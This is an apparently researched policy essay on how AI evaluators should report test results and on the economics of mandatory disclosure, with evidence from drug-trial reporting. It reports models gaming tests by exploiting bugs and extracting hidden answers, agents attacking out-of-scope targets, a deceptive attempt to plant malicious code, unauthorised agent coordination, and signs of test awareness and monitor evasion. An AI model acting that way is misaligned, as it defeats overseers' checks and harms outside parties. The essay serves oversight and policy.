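An invented example shows how much the scoring of cheating can affect a model's time horizon. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. It then makes ten attempts at ten-hour tasks, succeeding in four without cheating, failing in two without cheating, and cheating in the other four. Its success rate on the long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The formula gives time horizons of about 7, 29 and 510 hours. The scoring of four runs changes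 the estimate by a factor of about seventy because the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results on long tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results followed the same pattern.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

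Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task didn't allow. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the rate.

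Any of these figures alone would mislead a reader. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which makes OpenAI's new flagship look unremarkable and hides the cheating. 270 hours would look like an enormous leap. METR believed neither and relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. The judgement is plausible, but it depends less on METR's own measurements than a reader of a one-line summary would assume.

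METR also concluded that the model did not reach "Critical", the top level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model does not reach even the lower "High" level. Both may be right, but METR's published conclusion doesn't confirm OpenAI's. If OpenAI had written only that METR's testing was "consistent with" its own assessment, readers would have missed the difference.

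### Eleven fields

This case and the omissions in developers' system cards suggest what a common form should include:

1. The exact model version, and whether customers received the same one.
2. Which safeguards were on and which were off.
3. The evaluator's access and testing time, including anything it asked for and didn't get.
4. The effort spent on elicitation, meaning attempts to bring out the model's full ability, with the prompts, tools and token limits used.
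5. The number of tasks and runs, with confidence intervals.
6. The scoring rule, including the treatment of cheating and refusals, and the results under other reasonable rules if they differ much.
7. Results for the previous model on the same test and, where possible, for people.
8. Signs that the model recognised the test, and how the evaluator looked for them.
9. The evaluator's conclusion in its own words.
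10. The developer's reply.
11. Any redactions, with the reason for each and the evaluator's view of whether they matter.

METR's post already covers many of these items. METR had access to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. It disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that METR had not changed any conclusion because of OpenAI's review. But METR gave no figure for the cheating rate and didn't say how long the testing took.

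The safeguards field matters especially for government tests. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed.

A form should also require evaluators to say what each confidence interval covers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A rival that scores 87% may therefore be no better. That interval estimates how the model would do on other, similar questions. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on AISI's simulated network, and the interval around that result covers only further attempts on the same network.

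ISED's post also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which could go in the access field.

### Existing templates

The most detailed template is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria after taking comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. All the information has to be in one document. This would have helped readers of AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, who needed two accounts published 25 days apart.

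The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes a broader approach. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Canada and the US. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on how to run and document tests that a computer can mark. It builds on a draft from CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which invited comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

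The table compares both with the model report that developers send to the European AI Office under the EU Code of Practice.

| Field | STREAM | EU Code model report | International network's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the provider and settings |
| Safeguards | Yes | Risk with and without them | Yes, with the reason for the choice |
| Access and time | Only the time for interpreting results before release | Access and resources given to evaluators | No |
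| Elicitation | Yes | Yes | Yes, including settings tried and dropped |
| Runs and intervals | Yes | General duty to show validity and reproducibility | Yes |
| Scoring rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, with checks on AI graders |
| Comparison | Human baseline, or a reason for having none | Human baselines where applicable, and other versions | Suggested |
| Evaluation awareness | No | No separate item | Yes, if the model writes it down |
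| Evaluator's conclusion | Notable disagreements over interpretation | Evaluator's report, where confidentiality allows | No |
| Developer's reply | No separate item | Developer's reasons for release | No |
| Redactions | An independent body vouches for withheld details | Public summary can omit sensitive details | No |

The templates are strongest on how to run a test and weakest on the relationship between evaluator and developer. None combines the evaluator's own words, the developer's response and a reason for each deletion in a public document.

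A bigger problem is that the best templates apply least directly to the behaviour a disclosure law would most need to capture. Most of the alarming findings of 2026 came from agents that attacked networks, cheated or exceeded their permissions. STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. The network's guidance leaves out tests of propensities and safeguards, and refers evaluators elsewhere for the particular difficulties of testing agents.

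In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, using 23 criteria. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met at least once. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and describing elicitation in full. The three graders had also helped write STREAM. Because the reports came out before STREAM, the study is better evidence of which details were missing than of how developers would respond to a known standard.

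One of its examples shows how a small change in a test's format can hide an improvement between models. OpenAI gave o3 a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. A reader of OpenAI's report would therefore have seen no improvement. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI was not concealing the difference, since it had stated the format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

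### How much the evaluator could verify

A completed form can still be wrong if the evaluator had to rely on the developer's statements for most of it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

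Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level alongside its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The level would be a useful heading for the eleven fields, because it summarises the access field for people who won't read the details. But a high level could falsely reassure readers who take it to mean that the model is safe, since an auditor with excellent access may still conclude that the model is dangerous.

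They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. AISI recorded higher results for Claude Mythos Preview within about a month, after testing a newer version. A form should therefore include a date and list the changes that would lead the evaluator to test again.

### A completed form

The next table fills in the form for AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task. It draws on OpenAI's system card and Help Net Security's report of AISI's later account. The intervals assume independent runs.

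| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra; exact version not specified in the card |
| Safeguards | Cyber classifiers off; not mentioned in the card |
| Access and time | Testing time not given; follow-up experiments still running when the card came out |
| Elicitation | Hard cyber tasks with a simulated internet; effort not given |
| Runs and intervals | Unclear limits: 60 of 499 (12%; interval 9% to 15%). Explicit limits: 2 of 500 (0.4%; interval 0.05% to 1.4%) |
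| Scoring rule | Malicious actions against out-of-scope targets; AISI's later rate of 29.2% counts only complete supply-chain attacks |
| Comparison | None in the card; later, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, on complete supply-chain attacks |
| Evaluation awareness | No rate given; AISI said the evidence would be notably weaker if Astra attacked only after correctly working out that the targets were simulated |
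| Evaluator's conclusion | In substance, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models |
| Developer's reply | OpenAI was confident in the release because its own tests showed Astra respecting restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Redactions | Unknown |

On 3 September the comparison field would have been empty, and OpenAI would have had to tell readers either that AISI had not yet tested the older models or that it was withholding the results. The form would also have put OpenAI's confidence next to AISI's finding, so readers could see that the two supported different conclusions.

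Much of this would take little effort. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of STREAM's criteria, and suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best. Negotiating what to publish already takes time and would be the slowest part.

### Severity

A regulator with hundreds of reports would want to sort them by severity. In October three federal agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices that recommend severity scoring for incidents in training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as significant, uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, and a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

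Under this definition, an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker planted the instruction. If an agent sends confidential files to a stranger, that is a control incident when the agent decided to do it, but not when it followed a command hidden in a web page. The definition is sensible for studying what models do by themselves, but unhelpful for measuring harm, because the victim loses the same files either way.

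The Mythos 5 agent that tried to plant malicious code during AISI's July tests is also hard to score. It did no known damage because a maintainer refused the code, but it could have done a great deal, and its deception revealed something worrying about the model. There is no agreed way to weigh these against each other in a single score. Separate ratings for actual harm, possible harm and what the behaviour reveals would be more accurate, but officials could no longer rank every case on one list.

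Graders will also disagree about whether an agent's actions were safe. In an international testing exercise published by AISI, AI graders differed from human annotators at average rates of about 23% and 28%. The AI graders were more lenient in most languages because they missed nuance and inconsistencies. Human review of a sample would catch some of these errors, but small evaluators may not have the expert time for it.

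Even on a consistent scale, a falling severity score could mean either that models had become safer or that their problems were better hidden. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra later falsified far fewer labels than GPT-5.6 Sol in Apollo's test, but it also showed more signs than GPT-5.5 of recognising that it was being tested.

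### Behaviour without a category

Forms work best for behaviour people already expect. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents sharing information on an unauthorised message board. A tick-box for "unauthorised access" would have recorded the access but not the agents' coordination, which mattered more. A form written in 2025 might have had no box for coordination.

An open-ended field for unexpected behaviour would help, provided someone looks for such behaviour. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to search records of agents' work for cheating and other problems. These tools let evaluators check far more material than people could read, but they are better at finding behaviour that someone has described to them, so people still need to read some transcripts without a checklist.

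Free text is also hard to count or compare. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) favours assessments tailored to each organisation, which makes sense for a hospital choosing software, but a regulator comparing five developers needs more uniformity. ISED recognises this tension in its post and warns that rigid formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

A fixed set of core categories with an open field for other behaviours is a reasonable compromise. Officials could review the open entries each year and give recurring behaviours their own category. Statistics from before and after each revision would be hard to compare unless evaluators reported under both the old and new categories for a time, which would mean more work for them.

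### Training to the test

If a law named particular tests, developers would know what to train for. A model might then improve on those tests without becoming safer or more capable elsewhere. This can happen deliberately, or by accident when published questions end up in training data. ISED's post points out that developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so holding back only a few questions gives little protection.

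Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations that were meant to stay challenging for years but were "saturated in months". Amending a law takes longer than that, so it is safer for the law to specify the report's fields and let evaluators choose the tests.

Secret questions are one remedy. In July NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and an error made one of AISI's own tests impossible to solve. Publishing one representative question, as STREAM requires, would reveal little and give readers some idea of the difficulty.

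Evaluators can also compare a model's score on public questions with its score on withheld ones. A large gap suggests that the model was trained on the public questions. Small gaps take many questions to detect. If a model's true scores were 90% on public questions and 85% on withheld ones, an evaluator would need about 700 questions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The private test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's Claude 4 report had 33 questions in total.

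Regularly replacing the questions would make targeted training harder, but it would weaken comparisons between models tested in different years. Evaluators could run some old questions alongside the new ones, though this would take more computing and staff time.

If the form required a count of how often a model wrote that it was being tested, a developer could reduce the count by training the model not to write such things. The model would be just as able to recognise tests, but evaluators would find it harder to tell when it had. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, and the form could require every developer to say whether it had done so. An outside evaluator would need access to training records to check the answer. METR says that establishing whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal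 systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

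## How a duty to disclose changes the incentive to test

A standard form is useful only if someone has run a test, and a disclosure law can affect whether anyone does. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s in markets where sellers know, or could find out, more about a product than buyers do. In some of their models, sellers reveal everything without a law, while in others a firm that must publish its findings may prefer not to test.

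### Why silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. Only the seller knows how many apples are in a box, and the seller can't lie about the number. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, a buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing from being vague and states the true number.

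Economists call this process unravelling, and in principle it could happen among AI developers. Suppose three models attack targets outside their task in 0%, 5% and 20% of runs, and each developer knows its own rate. If all three keep quiet, customers assume the average, about 8%. The developer with the 0% model does better by publishing. Customers then assume 12.5% for the other two, so the developer with the 5% model publishes too, and customers can infer the 20% rate from the last developer's silence.

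Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, there is "no role for government intervention to encourage disclosure". Even a monopolist whose customers will never return would tell them the truth. But he also assumed that sellers don't lie and that buyers can check statements for free. He told readers to treat the policy conclusion with extreme caution, because the result fails once disclosure is costly.

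### Why it often fails for AI

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Outsiders often don't know whether an AI developer has run a particular test.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. A later article, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, explains that in models of this kind some sellers are silent because they have no information, so buyers can't assume the worst about every silent seller. Sellers with bad enough news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones.

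The protection this gives depends on how many developers test. Suppose 20% of models have a serious problem, a share *q* of developers run a test that always finds it, and those with clean results publish them. The silent developers are then the ones that didn't test and the ones that found the problem. The chance that a silent developer's model has the problem is

0.2 / (1 − 0.8*q*).

If half of developers test, a silent developer's model has a 33% chance of being dangerous, which is not much higher than the 20% for a model picked at random. If 90% test, the chance is 71%. Outsiders can treat silence as an admission only when they know that nearly every developer has tested.

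Google's break-ins fit this pattern. After three rivals had disclosed their own break-ins, an outsider might have treated Google's silence as a bad sign, but couldn't tell whether Google had anything to disclose.

When tests are sometimes inconclusive, a developer can also hide a bad result by staying silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test sometimes produces no clear answer. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI tests are often inconclusive. For example, METR published three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. A developer could credibly justify withholding a result like that.

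Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's results, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A buyer who knows how many results exist can adjust for this selection, but readers of a system card usually don't know. Suppose a model's scores on different safety tests are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the developer reports the best three. With five tests, those three would average about 67. With twenty tests, they would average about 90, although the model is no safer.

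The eleven-field form in the previous section doesn't solve this, because it describes only the tests included in the report. Developers would also need to list every test they ran. Milgrom acknowledged that his full-disclosure result assumes buyers can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", but outsiders can't verify that claim when an AI company makes it.

Buyers also don't always know what to ask. Grossman gives the example of a house, which can have too many possible defects for a buyer to ask about each one, and he accepts that a disclosure law may seem useful there. In the spring of 2026, a customer would hardly have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents were running an unauthorised message board.

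The most serious difficulty is that unravelling depends on customers, who punish silence by paying less. But Hugging Face wasn't a customer for the agents that attacked it during a test of an unreleased model. When a developer keeps a model in-house, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model has no customers to draw conclusions from the developer's silence. Better tests wouldn't change this. The case for a legal duty is therefore strongest for internal models and for harm to people who aren't customers.

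### When it pays not to know

A duty to disclose can create a different problem by discouraging testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) put this as a paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

A duty to disclose can reduce testing because it changes how buyers interpret silence. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a seller who publishes nothing has tested the product and found something bad, so the seller might as well test and publish. But if the law requires sellers to publish any results they have, and everyone obeys, buyers will conclude that a silent seller has no results. A seller who would rather not know can then skip the test without arousing suspicion.

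An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect an AI developer. A test costs the developer 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a problem. Early knowledge of the problem is worth 30, because the developer can fix it before it does damage. Disclosing it costs 50 in lost customers, lawsuits and attention from regulators. If the developer can stay silent, the expected value of testing is

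0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5.

If the developer must disclose what it finds but doesn't have to test, the expected value is

0.2 × (30 − 50) − 1 = −5.

The developer skips the test. The public still learns nothing, but now the developer doesn't learn of the problem either and can't fix it.

In this example, the developer would still test if disclosure cost less than 25. That helps explain why Moran's bill would keep reports confidential and limit their use against developers. If those protections cut the cost of disclosure to 10, testing would be worth 0.2 × (30 − 10) − 1 = 3. Officials would learn about the problem, but the public would not.

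The example leaves out the benefit to the developer of a good result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) includes this benefit in a model where a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. A safe result raises demand, so some firms still test when they must publish every result, though fewer than when they can hide bad ones. In the AI example, testing would be worthwhile again if good results added more than 5 to its expected value. The chance of a clean result is 80%, so that result would have to be worth more than 6.25 to the developer (0.8 × 6.25 = 5).

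Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either a duty to disclose or freedom to stay silent can be better for society. The duty makes better use of the information firms already have, but the freedom leads firms to gather more. Their calculation covers firms and their customers, but not a company like Hugging Face that is harmed by a model without being the developer's customer. Counting such companies would raise the estimated harm from hiding bad news.

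Shavell (1994), however, found in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that society benefits from requiring sellers to disclose. Buyers may still need the freedom to keep quiet. He also distinguished information that can raise the value of a thing from information that only provides foreknowledge. A test that lets a developer repair a model produces the first kind, so society has more to lose if a disclosure rule discourages it.

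*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies the case for mandatory disclosure. When owners know more than buyers before they investigate, a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure does better under some conditions. AI developers usually have this kind of prior knowledge. A developer with an early suspicion, like the OpenAI team that first noticed the message board, may have the most reason not to confirm it.

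All of this is theory, mostly about sales between two parties. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has skipped a test to avoid disclosing the result, though outsiders could rarely detect this. In July, by contrast, Anthropic searched its old test runs even though anything it found was bound to be embarrassing, and then published the results. Perhaps it valued the knowledge highly, or expected worse consequences if someone else found the break-ins first.

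### Requiring the test

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose the results, since firms could no longer respond by testing less. But actual testing rules have gaps. US regulations, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last.

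In the AI example, a thorough test leaves the developer 5 worse off, so the expected penalty for skipping it must be more than 5. If officials caught only one in ten developers that skipped it, the fine would have to be above 50.

Even then, the developer could run a poor test. Suppose a superficial test costs 0.1 and has a 2% chance of finding the problem. Its expected value is 0.02 × (30 − 50) − 0.1 = −0.5, so a developer required to test would choose it over the thorough one. A duty to test therefore needs minimum standards for effort and access. The EU Code's recommended testing time partly meets this need, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

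An evaluator that the developer doesn't choose can also give the developer a reason to test. Suppose this evaluator will test the model whatever the developer does, would find 80% of problems, and publishes them. A developer that hasn't tested now expects to lose 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8. Its own test would cost 5, so it tests. This assumes that publication costs the developer the same whoever finds the problem, and that the outsider's discovery comes too late to help the developer. The developer has this reason to test only if the evaluator would find more than half of the problems.

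| Rule | Value if the developer tests | Value if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence allowed | 5 | 0 | Test |
| Publication required, testing optional | −5 | 0 | No test |
| Confidential report that costs the developer 10, testing optional | 3 | 0 | Test |
| Publication and thorough testing required, with an expected fine of 10 for not testing | −5 | −10 | Test |
| Publication required, with an outside evaluator that finds 80% of problems | −5 | −8 | Test |

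The developer's control over the choice of test also matters. According to *Test Design*, when sellers choose what information to provide, pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and a social planner could improve on this by raising the standard for passing. A pass/fail certificate for GPT-6 Astra would have hidden the difference between its behaviour under vague and explicit instructions. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their verifier from a licensed list, but would require much more to be published than a pass or a fail.

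Official testing can also displace other checks. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, studied markets where firms test rivals' products, hoping to get them blocked from sale. They found that testing by a regulator crowds out this testing and can weaken firms' efforts to comply. Relying on competitors works well when there are a moderate number of them, with strong brands and high quality, a description that seems to fit the leading AI developers fairly well. But rivals can't test a model that is kept inside the company, and in the US no agency routinely blocks AI models from sale on a competitor's evidence.

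Liability can also encourage testing. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that customers who can always expect compensation no longer need information about risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure work equally well. In the AI example, liability would raise the value of finding a problem early. Once that value passed 55, the developer would test even if it had to publish. But this depends on whether victims can trace the harm and developers can pay for it, and a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's means.

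### Objections to compulsory publication

The most obvious objection is that a published result could help an attacker, which is why OpenAI left some details out of the Astra card. A law can usually avoid this by requiring disclosure of the finding but not the method behind it. For example, the public can learn a lot from the fact that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, though a hacker could do very little with it.

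This reply is weaker for models that anyone can download. Criminals can learn which model to use from even a bare statement that it is unusually good at some dangerous task, and the developer can't recall the model. Officials might sensibly get those results first and publish them after a delay, although they couldn't delay for long if others were likely to discover the same thing.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from findings about risk. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure would reduce a firm's future cash flows. The rate at which a model attacks outside targets may embarrass its developer, but rivals can't learn how to build anything from it. Evidence of how much AI speeds up a developer's own research also bears on risk, but it may show competitors what works. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting most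 of METR's best evidence in November.

If developers can withhold commercial details, they can also hide alarming findings, because readers can't tell whether a gap in a report contains a training method or a dangerous result. Sellers with bad test results can stay silent for a similar reason, since buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who never tested. Someone without a commercial interest therefore needs to read the full text. The official review of redactions in the FRONTIER Act would be a reasonable check, though it would not be a substitute for publication.

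In the US, developers could also argue that compulsory publication violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

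Test results fall between these cases. A count such as 60 attacks in 499 runs is a fact, and a system card accompanies a product on sale. A law that made a developer state whether its model poses a catastrophic risk would come closer to compelling an opinion on a disputed subject. The commercial argument is also weaker for a model the developer doesn't sell. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by requiring numbers and methods, and by having a government office publish the evaluator's report so that the developer doesn't have to publish someone else's judgement in its own documents.

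A more practical worry for evaluators is that developers will stop inviting them. If a law made developers publish whatever invited evaluators found, but didn't require them to invite anyone, the numerical example would apply to inviting evaluators as well as to testing. The most open developers would publish the most bad news. METR has already admitted that concern about future invitations affected its judgement when it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* lists whether certifiers report accurately and without bias among the main theoretical questions about disclosure.

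A legal right of access would answer this objection better than a promise of goodwill. If every large developer had to admit a qualified evaluator, none could avoid bad publicity by refusing access. This would require enough qualified evaluators, and few people have the necessary skills. A law that required publication before it required access could result in less outside testing than there is now.

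Finally, a broad duty could bury officials in trivial reports. Grossman described a similar problem in securities law, which requires companies issuing new stock to disclose every material fact. Buyers sue over omissions when something later goes wrong, so companies protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount. Readers then have to pay to interpret the disclosures, which may be too noisy to help them tell good sellers from bad ones.

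The legal protection in Moran's bill would remove part of this incentive. But the bill would penalise developers for failing to report, not for reporting too much, so a cautious developer would report everything. If officials received 1,000 reports, ten of them serious, and had time to read only 100 chosen at random, they would miss all ten serious reports about a third of the time.

Officials can improve those odds by letting developers count routine behaviour in periodic totals and report a case individually only when a model affects a real outsider, deceives the people overseeing it or defeats a security control. Some developers would classify serious cases as routine, but officials could check for this by requesting the full records behind a random sample of the totals, which would take far less time than reading every report.

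## Evidence from mandatory disclosure in other fields

Researchers have measured how people respond to disclosure rules in medicine and food safety. The best evidence comes from drug trials, because the US regulator holds results that companies chose not to publish.

### Selective publication of drug trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. For a long time it could choose which of those results to publish in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with the journals for two groups of antidepressants. The older group, which Turner first studied in 2008, has 12 drugs approved between 1987 and 2002, and the newer group has four approved between 2008 and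 2013.

A trial counted as positive if the drug clearly beat a placebo on the trial's main measure. Reporting counted as transparent if a journal article agreed with the FDA's conclusion. The table's last two rows give the drug's average advantage over the placebo in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' scores vary.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
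| Positive trials reported transparently | Nearly all | 15 of 15 |
| Negative trials reported transparently | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Advantage over placebo in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Advantage over placebo in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The journals exaggerated the benefit by about a third for the older drugs and a fifth for the newer ones. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared.

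Two of the four newer drugs account for all eight negative trials that companies didn't report transparently. Five trials of vilazodone and one of desvenlafaxine never appeared in a journal. Two more desvenlafaxine trials appeared only in a combined article, where a different method of handling patients who dropped out made the combined result statistically significant. The article didn't give the individual trials' unfavourable results until the fifth page of its results section. METR could have produced an equally misleading report on GPT-5.6 Sol by choosing one way of treating cheating after seeing all three estimates.

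Doctors couldn't treat a missing trial as bad news, because they didn't know it existed. The FDA knew because it receives the plan for each trial before the trial begins. A company therefore can't later hide the trial from the agency or switch its main measure. No American agency has a comparable list of AI tests. Developers could easily file plans for outside evaluations, but registering every informal test that staff run during training would be impractical.

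More than 300 journals now offer a related remedy called Registered Reports, where they decide before anyone knows a study's results whether to publish it. An evaluator and a developer could likewise agree on publication before the test, so that the developer couldn't bargain over a result it had already seen.

Several policies may explain the improvement. Leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required companies to register many trials and post their results publicly. But antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without the new policies.

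*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions before and after the 2007 law applied, and it also found that reporting improved. Companies posted results on the public registry for 10 of 101 trials before the law and all 41 after it. Among trials without a positive result, the share that companies left unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation fell from 17 of 29 to 1 of 6. Because only six later trials lacked a positive result, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about 8% of the time.

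Both comparisons cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they leave out trials of drugs that companies abandoned. A study of system cards would similarly miss models that the developer never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

### A reporting duty with little enforcement

Under the 2007 law, the sponsor of a covered trial must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main measure. The government didn't publish detailed rules until late 2016, and the first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

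DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of the trials (64%), including 1,722 (41% of the total) on time. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018. The US government reported 31% of its trials on time, the lowest rate of any type of sponsor.

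Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-industry sponsors, after adjustment for other differences between trials. The sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the main laws cover a few large companies with many lawyers.

Sponsors that don't report trial results can face fines of roughly $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues think the poor compliance is probably due to a lack of enforcement. The FDA's later record supports them. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. When campaigners petitioned the FDA for tougher action, it agreed to publish the preliminary notices but refused to commit to imposing fines, according to Citeline's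 *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

A large penalty may deter little if it is rarely imposed. A sponsor that reported a trial's results a year late could owe $3.65 million. DeVito and colleagues found 1,523 unreported trials. If the FDA sent formal notices for eight of them and every notice led to a full year's fine, the expected fine for each trial would be roughly $19,000. The much larger daily penalties in Moran's bill would also do little to deter AI developers who expected the Commerce Department never to impose them.

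On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily with the rules on disclosing clinical trial results. FDA (2026) describes this as an extra step before it considers further action. The agency's own analysis had found no results for 29.6% of eligible studies, according to Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). That is lower than the 36% DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial.

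Even a weakly enforced duty may increase disclosure. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' trials that were due to report had no results on the American registry. The US law covered only four of the unreported trials. The comparison is loose, because British universities may have published elsewhere and differ from American sponsors in other ways, but the gap between 90% and 36% is large.

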